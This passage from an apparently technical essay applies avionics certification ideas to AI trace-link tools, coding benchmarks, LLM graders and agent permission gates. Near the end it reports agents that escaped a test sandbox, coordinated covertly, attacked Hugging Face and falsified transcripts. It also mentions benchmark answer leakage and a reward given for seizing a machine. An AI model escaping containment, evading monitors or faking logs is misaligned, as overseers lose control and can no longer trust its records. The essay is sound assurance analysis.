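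Checking the output is therefore usually the better choice. An engineer can compare a draft of LLR-58 with HLR-21 in a few minutes. A short script can partly check the test cases by computing A and (B or C) for all eight combinations of LLR-58's three inputs and rejecting any test case with the wrong expected result. A coverage analyser can then show whether the tests achieve MC/DC. If the team relies on these tools instead of a review, it has to qualify them, but both are much easier to test than a language model.

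Running the tests does not show whether they are correct. A language model that reads the program while writing tests may copy the mistake in line 4 into a test's expected result, just as an engineer might. A team can reduce this risk by giving the model only the requirements.

### How many trace links the models find

Researchers measure trace-link tools by recall, the share of true links that the tool finds, and precision, the share of its proposed links that are true. Banerjee and colleagues gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, one requirement at a time with all of a project's code files, and asked which files the requirement traced to. On three Java systems, the model averaged 80.9% recall and 17.8% precision with a prompt that favoured false links over missed ones. When one copy of the model argued for links, a second argued against them and a third decided, recall fell to 71.0%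 and precision rose to 24.5%.

Dronology, which manages drone flights, is the closest of the three systems to avionics. It has 57 requirements, 184 code files and 393 true links.

| Method on Dronology | True links found | False links | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, cautious prompt | 101 | 126 | 25.7% | 44.5% |
| One pass, inclusive prompt | 274 | 1,225 | 69.7% | 18.3% |
| Debate, inclusive prompt | 198 | 554 | 50.4% | 26.3% |

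The two single-pass prompts differ by one sentence, so a description of the tool is incomplete without the exact prompt. With the inclusive prompt, an engineer has to check 1,499 proposed links instead of all 10,488 possible pairs, but would have to check the other 8,989 pairs to find the 119 links the model missed.

Essam, Wael and colleagues (2026), engineers at the Egyptian company CairoMotive, report much higher precision in *Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability*. Their tool reached 90.0% precision and 68.7% recall on 535 requirements, components and test specifications from six car systems. It did worst at linking requirements to tests, which they attribute to differences in vocabulary. They claim that this recall satisfies ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, because the tool misses fewer than one link in three. This is hard to accept, since they also say that the standard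 calls for complete traceability.

Their system also accepts links automatically when the model's confidence is high enough. When the team kept only links with a confidence of at least 0.9, no expert reviewed them, and 98.3% were true, but recall was only 34%. An avionics team that worked this way would have to qualify the tool, because nobody would check the accepted links for errors.

Automatic completeness reports can also mislead. Essam and colleagues' system rated 100% of traceability paths complete with conflict detection off and 34% with it on, although the average number of links per dataset hardly changed (65.6 and 64.4).

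In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) tested language models from 2024 on finding links between requirements and design elements in an aerospace system. The best balance was a recall of 67% with a precision of 46%. Asking whether a design element "directly" fulfils a requirement raised GPT-4o Mini's precision from 38% to 49% without lowering its recall. A small Llama model found only 6% of the links with a prompt containing this word, compared with 39% with a prompt designed for that model. Using an old prompt with a new model therefore in effect creates a new tool. Alturayeif and colleagues envisage human analysts reviewing the proposed links.

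In avionics, false links are more dangerous than missed ones if no one reviews the links. A missed link leaves a gap for an engineer to investigate, but a false link can hide a real gap, such as the one at line 4 of the altitude alert. The inclusive prompt produced nearly seven false links per Dronology file, so a file with no requirement behind it could easily have received one. Traceability researchers usually treat missed links as worse, which makes sense when someone reviews every link, because an analyst can reject a false link but may never find a missed one.

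Links to whole files are also too coarse for this purpose. All four lines of the altitude alert would probably be in one file, so a correct link from HLR-21 to that file would not expose line 4.

The best argument for relying on these tools is that people make tracing mistakes too, and a qualified tool only has to be as trustworthy as the process it replaces. Banerjee and colleagues describe industrial trace records as frequently missing, incomplete or out of date. To argue that a model matches its engineers, a team would have to measure the engineers' recall on the same requirements. The results so far support using language models to suggest links that engineers may have overlooked, but not relying on a model's report that no links are missing.

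All these percentages depend on people's judgments of which links are correct. One of Banerjee and colleagues' reference lists links a use case about visitor feedback to a file that doesn't mention feedback, visits or comments. The link may be right, since the feature also updates a list of sites, but if it is wrong, a tool that correctly omits it gets a lower score.

### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

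The same problem affects SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three software experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and removing those with faults.

Many faults survived this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, this figure does not estimate the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share across all 500 would be 16.4%.

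In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another task, the description covers only one of the three bugs that the tests check for.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the release that introduced it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

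OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. Engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken.

The audit sorts the faults into four main types, each of which has a counterpart in avionics:

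| Fault in the benchmark | Counterpart in avionics |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests reject correct solutions over an unstated detail | A test case checks something that no requirement mentions |
| An underspecified prompt leaves out behaviour that the tests demand | A requirement is missing |
| Low-coverage tests let an incomplete fix pass | A requirement lacks adequate tests |
| A misleading prompt points to the wrong behaviour | A requirement and its test conflict |

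A benchmark's developers could therefore look for these faults with a trace table that links each check in the hidden tests to a sentence in the task description. They would find no sentence for `get_annotation`. Making the table would be tedious, but a language model could propose the links for a person to review.

Another audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole set and gave a lower figure, with 15% to 24% of the tasks judged unsolvable. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the most common label from the engineers in OpenAI's audit was low-coverage tests, which make a task too easy, not unsolvable. Excluding those tasks lowers the engineers' total from 34.1% to 24.7%, just above the top of the forum post's range.

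A model can pass a broken task. The best score on the public tasks was 80.3%, or 587 passes. The engineers rejected 249 of the public tasks, leaving 482, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. The model may have submitted incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted, guessed unstated details, or already known the answers.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions during the test from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes). A benchmark's operational requirements would have to state how to score such runs. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, ten of them by copying. Its score is 60% if copied solutions count as passes, 50% if they count as failures, and about 56% (50 of 90) if the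 evaluator excludes those tasks.

Mathematical benchmarks can also contain errors, even though their answers are easier to mark. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the very hard problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, also from Epoch AI, reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In the hardest tier, it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed seven. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, so a reported score needs a version number, just as a tool's qualification does.

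Whether a fault is dangerous depends on how people use the score. If a company uses a coding benchmark to decide whether a model is reliable enough to sell, the worst faults are weak tests and leaked answers, which raise the score. If it uses the same benchmark to detect a dangerous level of skill, overly strict tests are worse, because they can hide the skill. A benchmark could be good enough for one use and not the other, which is why DO-330 begins with the tool's purpose.

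### One model, two harnesses

A score also depends on the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model retains from earlier steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results for the same model under two harnesses.

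With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations so that the model can continue (compaction). The table shows four of the six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
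|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made a bigger difference than the effort setting. With the Standard harness, the model even did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

ARC Prize reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. Quoting a score without naming its harness causes confusion. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports compared this with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its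 own launch coverage.

The like-for-like comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, had already shown how much retained reasoning and compaction helped Sol.

DO-330 ties a tool's qualification to its operational environment. The equivalent for a benchmark is to test the model with the harness and settings used in service. If a company plans to deploy Astra with retained reasoning, the Standard score understates what the product can do. In a test of dangerous skills, understating ability would be a more serious mistake than overstating it.

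*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores differed from OpenAI's: a more powerful harness, more computation, or a different subset of the problems. Without a record of all three, nobody can tell whether two different scores are inconsistent.

### How reliable are language models as graders?

A grader decides whether an AI system's output passes. It may be a set of conventional tests, as in SWE-bench, or a language model that reads the output. A language model can judge qualities that are hard to test with code, such as whether an explanation is clear or whether a fix addresses the cause of a bug.

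In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents and human engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks. The agents could run tests and inspect each project, and a researcher made the final decision on their findings. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken. If they were right about all of them, the agents' process missed at least 49, or about 20%, even with the researcher's review. The engineers may have been too severe in some cases, so the true miss rate could be lower.

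The engineers and the agents differed most on low-coverage tests, which was the most common label among the engineers for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI suggests that the agents' process undercounted tasks with several faults. This is a worrying weakness in a grader, because low-coverage tests let wrong answers pass.

The audit cannot show how many broken tasks the first filter missed, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Engineers could have estimated the number by reviewing a random sample of those tasks. If they had reviewed 100 and found no faults, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the passed tasks were broken.

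Language models were nevertheless very useful in these audits. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. An update a month later, following a human review, addressed errors in even more problems, though some of these may have been less serious. Expert mathematicians had already vetted the problems without finding these errors. A model that flags possible faults for people to confirm can be very useful even if it misses some, but anyone who treats unflagged items as correct needs to know how many faults it misses.

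### What the qualification of one grader would contain

Suppose a company is testing a model that repairs bugs in Python programs. Conventional tests check each repair but miss some incomplete ones. For every repair that passes the tests, a second language model reads the bug report and the changed code and decides whether the repair fixes the bug. No person reads the repairs that the second model approves.

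The company first needs a limit on undetected failures. It expects 5% of these repairs to be failures and will accept undetected failures in at most 0.1% of all runs. The miss rate, meaning the share of failures that the grader approves, can therefore be at most:

0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02, or 2%

The calculation for a run of passed tests applies here too. To show a miss rate of at most 2% with 95% confidence, the grader must catch all of 149 independent known failures, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. If the company decides in advance to allow one miss, it needs 236 failures. At a 20% miss rate, the agents' process in the SWE-bench Pro audit would be expected to miss about 30 of the 149, so it would almost certainly fail.

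The qualification record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stated use | Decide whether a repair fixes the reported bug, for Python changes of up to 300 lines that have passed the project's tests |
| Frozen version | Dated model version, exact prompt, temperature, harness version and number of attempts |
| Known-bad samples | 149 failed repairs, each for a different bug, which the grader's developers have not used |
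| Known-good samples | 300 repairs that engineers have confirmed as correct |
| Required result | No missed failures; no more than nine false alarms |
| Response to errors | A person reads the repair if the grader gives no clear verdict or the text is too long for it |
| Known problems | Types of bug that the grader handles badly, with instructions to send them to a person |

Known-good samples are necessary because a grader that rejected everything would catch all 149 failures. False alarms also distort the results. Suppose the grader misses 2% of failures and wrongly rejects 3% of good repairs. In 10,000 runs with 500 failures, it would reject 490 bad repairs and 285 good ones, so the apparent failure rate would be 7.75% instead of 5%. If the company knows both error rates, it can correct for them:

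True failure rate = (share rejected − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0775 − 0.03) / 0.95 = 0.05. People could also read the 775 rejected repairs to find the good ones, which would take far less time than reading all 10,000.

The hardest part is obtaining the known failures. If engineers collect them from repairs that the grader has rejected, the sample will contain none of the grader's misses, and the grader will seem perfect. They could read random repairs instead, but at a failure rate of 5% they would have to read about 2,980 to find 149 failures. Reading about as many random approved repairs (2,995) and finding no failures would show directly that at most 0.1% of approved repairs are bad. Testing the miss rate therefore saves work only if the company already has failures or can make them.

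Engineers can create failing samples by damaging correct repairs. In a similar experiment on requirements, researchers removed a low-level requirement, and GPT-3.5 detected the gap in coverage 99.7% of the time, according to *Working Document*, a review of 94 papers by Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025). But a missing requirement may be easier to notice than one with a wrong number in it, so the 149 samples should include subtle failures, preferably real ones from the model under test.

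Some of the test cases used to qualify a language model as a grader should also contain misleading comments. A coverage analyser ignores comments, but a language model processes them with the code. Banerjee and colleagues found translation errors in one system's comments, including one that reversed the meaning of a function's result, and concluded that such comments could bias the model. The comment "handles all empty inputs" might lead a grader to accept a repair even if the code doesn't handle such inputs.

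Engineers can also mislabel the samples. If 2% of the 149 supposed failures are really correct repairs, a perfect grader will approve about three of them and fail its qualification. In SWE-bench Verified, 82 faulty tasks survived review by three experts, which suggests that such mislabeling could easily happen. Someone should re-examine the samples on which the grader and the label disagree, but the company also has to recheck some on which they agree. Otherwise, it will correct only the labels that count against the grader.

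DO-330's rules on changed tools suggest when the company should analyse the effect and probably repeat the test:

- The supplier changes or withdraws the grader's model.
- Someone edits the prompt, the harness or the way the software reads the verdict.
- The company starts testing a new model, whose failures may look different.
- The repairs become longer or use another programming language.
- The failure rate rises. At 15%, a 2% miss rate would leave undetected failures in 0.3% of runs, three times the limit.
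- Someone finds a failure that the grader approved.

If the company changes the grader's prompt to catch a failure it missed, it needs new samples, because the old ones have influenced the grader. The company also needs to control which version of the model it uses, because a language model that runs on a supplier's computers may change without notice unless the supplier offers fixed versions. Even with a fixed version, the company may not know what else has changed in the service.

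The company should also decide what it will use the grader's verdicts for. By analogy with DO-178C, the grader meets criterion 3 if it replaces only a human reading of the repairs. If the company also uses the approvals to justify skipping a trial release, the grader meets criterion 2 and needs stronger evidence. If the company uses the verdicts to train the repair model, the grader can introduce errors as well as miss them, because training will favour bad repairs that the grader approves. The final tests would then need a different grader.

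### Errors shared by the grader and the tested model

The 149-sample calculation assumes that the samples represent the failures the grader will encounter. This assumption may be wrong if the grader and the repair model are versions of the same language model. For example, both might treat every fourth year as a leap year, including 2100, which is not one. The repair model would then write a faulty date calculation, and the grader would approve it because of the same mistake.

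Even a few failures caused by shared misunderstandings can push undetected failures over the company's limit. If they make up 10% of all failures and the grader catches none of them, its miss rate is at least 10%. With a failure rate of 5%, at least 0.5% of all runs would then be undetected failures, five times the limit. The grader could still catch all 149 known failures if they came from an older model or from engineers who damaged correct repairs, because those failures may not involve the shared misunderstanding.

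Adding another grader from the same model family may not catch many more failures. Two graders that each miss 10% of failures would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but close to 10% if they missed mostly the same failures. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both produced false proofs because of a fault in a library they shared. With language models, the common cause could be similar training data, which comparing their software libraries would not reveal.

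Banerjee and colleagues' results also show that asking the same model for second and third opinions can make a checker miss more true links. GPT-5 played all three roles in the debate. On Dronology, the debate removed more than half of the false links, but the final list contained 76 fewer true links than the single pass had found and missed 195 of the 393. The results do not show whether shared misunderstandings or other causes led to the additional misses.

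The company can reduce the risk by using a grader from a different developer, although models from different developers may have learned the same mistakes from the same public text. Conventional tests are more clearly independent, and a test with a date in 2100 would expose the leap-year error whatever either model had learned. Engineers can also read random samples of approved repairs for as long as the grader is in use. If they read 300 and find no bad repairs, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved repairs are bad. That bound is ten times the company's limit of 0.1%, but the sample would reveal a large shared error that the original 149 samples had missed.

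## Traceability for language-model agents

A grader usually judges an agent's finished work, such as a repaired program. But an agent can also do harm while working, for instance by deleting a file or issuing an unapproved refund. Companies that deploy agents therefore write rules for how the work gets done, both in policy documents and in a system prompt, which is text that the surrounding program places at the start of the model's input. They also set permissions that limit what the agent's tools can do.

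### Requirement, implementation and test

For the altitude alert, HLR-21 is a requirement and line 3 is part of the implementation. Deleting HLR-21 from the requirements document would leave the program unchanged. An agent's system prompt is part of the implementation, even though it reads like a requirement, because deleting a sentence from it changes the model's input and may change what the agent does.

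It is therefore clearer to keep the requirement in a separate, approved policy. The implementation then consists of the prompt, the model, the harness and the permissions, and engineers can trace each policy rule to a sentence in the prompt, a permission or both. They need the full prompt to do this. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) notes that OpenAI's coding tool Codex assembles its instructions from several layers of files, so a reviewer who reads only one file may miss a conflicting rule in another.

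Tests need to check whether an agent follows policy as well as whether it completes its tasks. *PROBE* (2026) treats policy compliance separately, covering which tools an agent may call, with which inputs and after which confirmations. If the policy requires the customer to confirm a refund, an agent that issues the correct refund without asking completes the task but breaks the policy.

Companies write policies in ordinary language, but an agent's log records its behaviour as a series of tool calls, so checking compliance requires translating each policy into a test of the log. For example, "Tell the customer the amount before issuing a refund" might become a check that every refund in the log follows a message stating the same amount. *MANTRA* (2026) describes a system that generates such checks automatically from written procedures and descriptions of the agent's tools. The translation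 is a trace link that can be wrong, and if it is, an agent can pass the check without following the policy.

### Tracing the document instead of the agent

Nobody can trace a model's weights to a sentence in its prompt. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, proposes applying avionics practice to the governing document instead, since its text stays still while people examine it. He draws three demands from DO-178C and DO-330:

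- **Links:** every rule in the document has a way of checking it, and every check leads back to a rule.
- **Expiry:** the document states which events, dates or failed assumptions require someone to revalidate it.
- **Evidence:** the document says what would show compliance and how much is enough. "Review outputs before accepting them" fails this test because it gives no criteria and no action to take if an output falls short.

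The second demand adapts DO-330's rules on changed tools. A company that replaced an agent's model would have to show that the old prompt still worked with the new model.

The best argument for the proposal concerns vague requirements. A programmer who can't tell what a requirement means has to ask before writing the code. A language model usually produces something anyway, so the gap may stay hidden until the agent is in use. Zietsman concludes that the document is the last fixed point where people can reliably look for gaps.

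His main evidence comes from an earlier study, *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (2026). It covers 34 AGENTS.md files, which hold a software project's instructions for coding agents. Three language models scored each file from 0 to 5, with up to one point each for defining success, giving quality criteria, setting limits, distinguishing kinds of data and requiring a final check.

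Each file in Zietsman's study has three scores, and 38 of the 102 scores (37%) fall below his threshold of 2.5. He reports this as 37% of the files. The share below the threshold ranges from 15% with Gemini to 50% with Claude. Under his scoring rules, however, any total below 3.0 is structurally incomplete, so the 37% leaves out totals from 2.5 up to 3.0. Zietsman discloses that he wrote the file with the highest average score.

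In the later paper, Zietsman adds two criteria to form his own framework, PromptQ, and the share of files scoring below half marks rises to 94%. He attributes the rise to the longer list of criteria. But the average total on the original five also fell, from 2.81 to 2.02, when a different panel of models scored the files, so part of the rise comes from harsher marking. He acknowledges that finding a gap with his own framework doesn't validate the framework.

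One result that depends less on judgement is that none of the 34 files specified when it should expire or what should trigger a review. The first study also found that one file referred the agent to a second governing document that did not exist, a broken link that a very simple program could detect.

### Does a well-formed document constrain the agent?

Neither study measured what agents did, but two experiments with coding agents suggest that written instructions affect how agents work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) finds that four agents generally followed the instructions in instruction files and ran more tests as a result, but that the files did not significantly change how many tasks the agents completed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detects no gain in correctness across three Python projects, although one way of supplying the instructions reduced wasted test runs.

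An agent that generally follows an instruction may still break it when compliance matters. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) turns regulations into individual rules and checks them against complete records of agents' tool calls. Compliance often fell sharply under pressure, such as a claim of urgency or an appeal to authority, while agents continued to complete their tasks.

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested airline customer-service agents whose system prompts contained the company's policy. A second model was then added to check each agent's actions against the policy and the conversation so far, and to tell the agent how to correct any problem. The share of tasks that succeeded in all four trials rose by 12 percentage points for two agents and 6 for a third. The policy was already in the prompt, so at least some of the earlier failures were not due to missing policy text.

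This evidence supports writing clear instructions, but not treating a good document score as evidence of good behaviour. In avionics, a well-written requirement is useful because reviews and tests then show that the program meets it. Zietsman accepts that a complete document cannot constrain the running model, and claims only that a stated expiry condition gives people a reason to look again. That benefit is modest but takes very little effort. A direct test of whether more complete documents improve behaviour would remove one part of a document at a time, such as its limits, and compare the number of violations in the same scenarios.

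### The configuration that identifies an agent

Test results are useful only if engineers know which agent produced them. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) lists seven components that together determine an agent's behaviour. For each component, the table gives a change that could make old test results misleading.

| Component | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Source code | The harness starts discarding old messages sooner |
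| Model version | The supplier replaces the model behind the same name |
| Instructions | Someone deletes "stop and ask" from the prompt |
| Retrieval settings | The agent starts searching a folder of outdated design notes |
| Tool definitions | The command-line tool gains internet access |
| Runtime settings | Someone raises the limit on steps per task |
| Environment | The agent moves from a test server to a live one |

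Some of these parts should differ between testing and use. Azarang therefore asks teams to declare in advance which parts must match exactly and which may vary, such as the server name. If a part that must match has changed, the earlier tests no longer justify releasing the agent.

He then examined the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 for building and releasing software and 27 for running models and agents. By default, none records a checksum of the agent's whole configuration, though 16 of the 27 model and agent platforms record a version number.

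A version number identifies software less reliably than a checksum because the contents can change while the number stays the same. In Google's Vertex AI, a numbered version of an agent can contain a file's storage address instead of the file itself. On Vercel, a team can change which model answers requests without releasing a new version of the application.

Records of who approved a release are also standard on a smaller share of model and agent platforms (8 of 27) than of software platforms (13 of 20).

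Azarang worked alone and used Claude to grade the documentation, but his method included a second grading done independently of the first. The two gradings agreed on the configuration checksum for 43 of the 47 platforms, and the second found no platform that recorded one by default. The survey covers what vendors document, so a platform might record more or less in practice.

He also compared what 30 public software projects declared about their releases with what they published. He chose 15 of them because they had adopted tools that produce signed records of how each released file was built. He could check only seven of the 15 on their release pages, and five of those seven had the promised records. This evidence concerns ordinary software releases, not agents.

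Without waiting for the platforms, teams can keep the prompt, tool definitions and settings in one set of files, fix the model version, and write a checksum of those files into every test result and run log. For a model on a supplier's computers, the checksum can cover the model's version name but not its weights, which the customer doesn't have. Like the checksum on the distance estimator's weights, it can show that two configurations are the same, but not that either is good.

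### A trace table for a coding agent

Suppose a company lets an agent fix bugs, but only in the files listed in its ticket, the written request for each fix. One ticket says that the program shows the wrong weekday for dates after February 2100, and it lists `calendar.py` and `test_calendar.py`. The trace table might look like this:

| Item | Record | What engineers can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement AG-4 | The agent changes only files listed in its ticket | Whether this is the right rule, by review |
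| Instruction IN-9 | "Change only the files listed in the ticket. If the fix needs another file, stop and ask." | Whether the text matches AG-4, but not whether the model will always follow it |
| Permission PC-2 | A program outside the agent's control refuses to change any other file | Whether the program is correct, by review, tests and structural coverage |
| Scenario TS-1 | The fix needs only the listed files | Whether the agent can still do its job |
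| Scenario TS-2 | The fix needs `settings.py`, which is not listed | How often the agent stops and asks |
| Scenario TS-3 | A comment in `calendar.py` says to edit `settings.py` | How often the comment overrides IN-9 |
| Scenario TS-4 | A formatting command would rewrite every file | Whether PC-2 covers commands as well as direct edits |
| Run log | Ticket version, configuration checksum, and every attempted change with PC-2's decision | What happened in this run |

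The central line of PC-2 could be very short:

```
if Real_Path(File) in Ticket.Files then Write(File); else Refuse(File); end if;
```

`Real_Path` finds the file's true location, in case a shortcut makes `settings.py` appear under a permitted name. Engineers can trace this line to AG-4, review it and test both outcomes, as they would for the altitude alert. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends permission gates because they move control from fragile text to interfaces that software can enforce.

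TS-4 would expose the common mistake of making PC-2 part of the agent's editing tool, which lets shell commands bypass it. The company can correct this by having the operating system make every other file read-only for the agent's account. Engineers should therefore trace AG-4 to every way the agent can change a file.

The link from IN-9 to the agent's behaviour depends on the model. To measure how often the agent attempts a forbidden change, engineers can run TS-2 in a disposable copy of the project, with PC-2 set to record such changes but not block them. If 300 independent runs produce no attempts, the attempt rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule. There could still be nearly 100 attempts over 10,000 similar tickets, and PC-2 would have to block them all.

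A new model or an edited prompt changes the configuration, so the company has to repeat the scenarios that depend on the model. But the test results for PC-2 still apply as long as PC-2 and the system it runs on stay the same.

PC-2 does not establish whether a permitted change is a good one. For example, the agent could make the tests pass by deleting the failing test in `test_calendar.py`, which is on the list. To catch this, a reviewer has to trace each changed line upward to the ticket, as with line 4 of the altitude alert. The agent could record its reason for each change as it works. Essam and colleagues distinguish links made this way from links that a model recovers afterwards. Someone still has to check that the link is correct in both cases.

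### Run-time assurance

PC-2 resembles what aviation engineers call run-time assurance. They let a component run without proving that it always behaves correctly, but surround it with conventional software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits. A monitor checks the aircraft's state or the component's output. If either approaches a limit, a switch transfers control to a simpler backup that engineers can assure by ordinary means.

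Suppose a neural network steers a drone along a pipeline, and the drone must stay above 300 feet. If the drone can descend at 1,000 feet a minute and takes three seconds to start climbing, it may lose 50 feet after a monitor reacts. The monitor therefore has to switch control to a conventional autopilot at 350 feet or higher, plus a margin for errors in the altitude reading. The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the autopilot, and doesn't require anyone to explain the network's weights.

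The approach carries over to agents under four conditions:

- **A measurable limit.** A program can check whether a file is on a list or a refund is under $200. It cannot reliably check whether an email is misleading.
- **Complete coverage.** The monitor has to see every route to the harm, including commands and other programs that the agent can start.
- **A safe fallback.** Refusing to change a file does no damage, but stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records might, so the company would need a tested way to undo the move.
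- **Separation.** The drone's network only outputs steering commands, so it has no means of rewriting its monitor. An agent with a command line may have one, unless the monitor runs where the agent has no access.

Companies can sometimes redesign a task to meet the first condition. A conventional program would have difficulty determining from a conversation whether a customer has agreed to a refund, but it can easily check whether the customer pressed a button marked "Accept $80".

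Where this isn't possible, a second language model can act as the monitor. Kang and colleagues report that theirs caught more policy violations, with fewer blocked actions, than guards that check only the inputs to each tool call. Such a monitor is a useful addition to PC-2 but a poor replacement for it, because it can miss violations. The company has to measure its miss rate as it would for a grader.

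### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, in a sandbox meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

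METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Both the message board and the attack were unintended functions, since no requirement specified them.

Part of the unintended function was in conventional software. The agents had permission to install software packages from an internal server, and that permission traces to a real need. But the server also let each agent see signs of what others had done there, and the agents used this to leave messages. The analysis of unrequested functions that DO-330 requires from TQL-4 upward might have revealed this shared channel. It probably wouldn't have revealed the previously unknown security flaws that the agents also exploited.

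The tests also had faults. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Monitoring alone did not contain the agents. An alert in late June led staff to find earlier activity of the same kind, but they decided they did not need to stop the test. A monitor that only raises an alarm does not provide run-time assurance, because the limit holds only if someone acts in time.

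The incident offers mixed evidence on whether written instructions restrain agents. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside the scope of their tasks, so a clearer statement of scope might not have stopped them. But in preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that the harness and system prompt from its products could cut such behaviour to less than 1% of its earlier rate. OpenAI changed both together, so the experiments don't show how much the prompt contributed. If a reduction to 1% had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained.

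### What a log can prove

A log is useful as evidence only if the agent cannot alter it. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so that a transcript could show one command while the computer ran another. The cases METR noticed were small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in either case PC-2 should write the coding agent's log and store it where the agent has no access.

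Even an accurate log records only what happened. In avionics, a test result counts as evidence because it links to a test case and a requirement that define what should have happened. A log of the Hugging Face attack could list every command in order, but none of those commands would trace to a requirement.

Investigators may also trace behaviour back to its cause. METR wants them to ask whether particular training runs reinforced it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI found some examples of such reinforcement. In one training task, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but its tools couldn't do this. It gained full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. That record helps explain why a model might later probe its surroundings, but it doesn't trace the behaviour to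 a requirement, because nobody had decided that agents should take over machines to finish their tasks.

Evidence that the coding agent was allowed to make a change has to include the ticket as it stood before the run. Otherwise, someone could add `settings.py` to the ticket after the agent changed that file, and the logged change would look authorised. Azarang's test for a release includes the order of events. An entitled person must have approved the specific version in question, at the right point relative to the evidence for it. For tickets, this means recording who approved each version of the file list and when. If the agent can edit tickets, it can also add `settings.py` to its own list, so the company needs a second permission that prevents this.

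## Where the reasoning behind avionics certification fails for AI

The documents behind avionics certification rarely explain why following them should make software safe. The reasoning comes down to seven premises:

1. People can write down the intended function in advance.
2. Engineers can read each part of the implementation and justify it.
3. A passed test is evidence about repeated runs and similar inputs.
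4. The approved configuration and its operating conditions stay fixed.
5. The software behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.
6. An independent authority can withhold approval, and it learns from failures.
7. Experience shows that the practice works.

How far these points hold depends on the kind of AI. The three kinds considered here are a small frozen network (such as those for ACAS Xu and Recommended Cruise Level), a general-purpose language model, and an agent built on a language model (such as the one that fixes bugs from tickets).

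### Writing down the intended function

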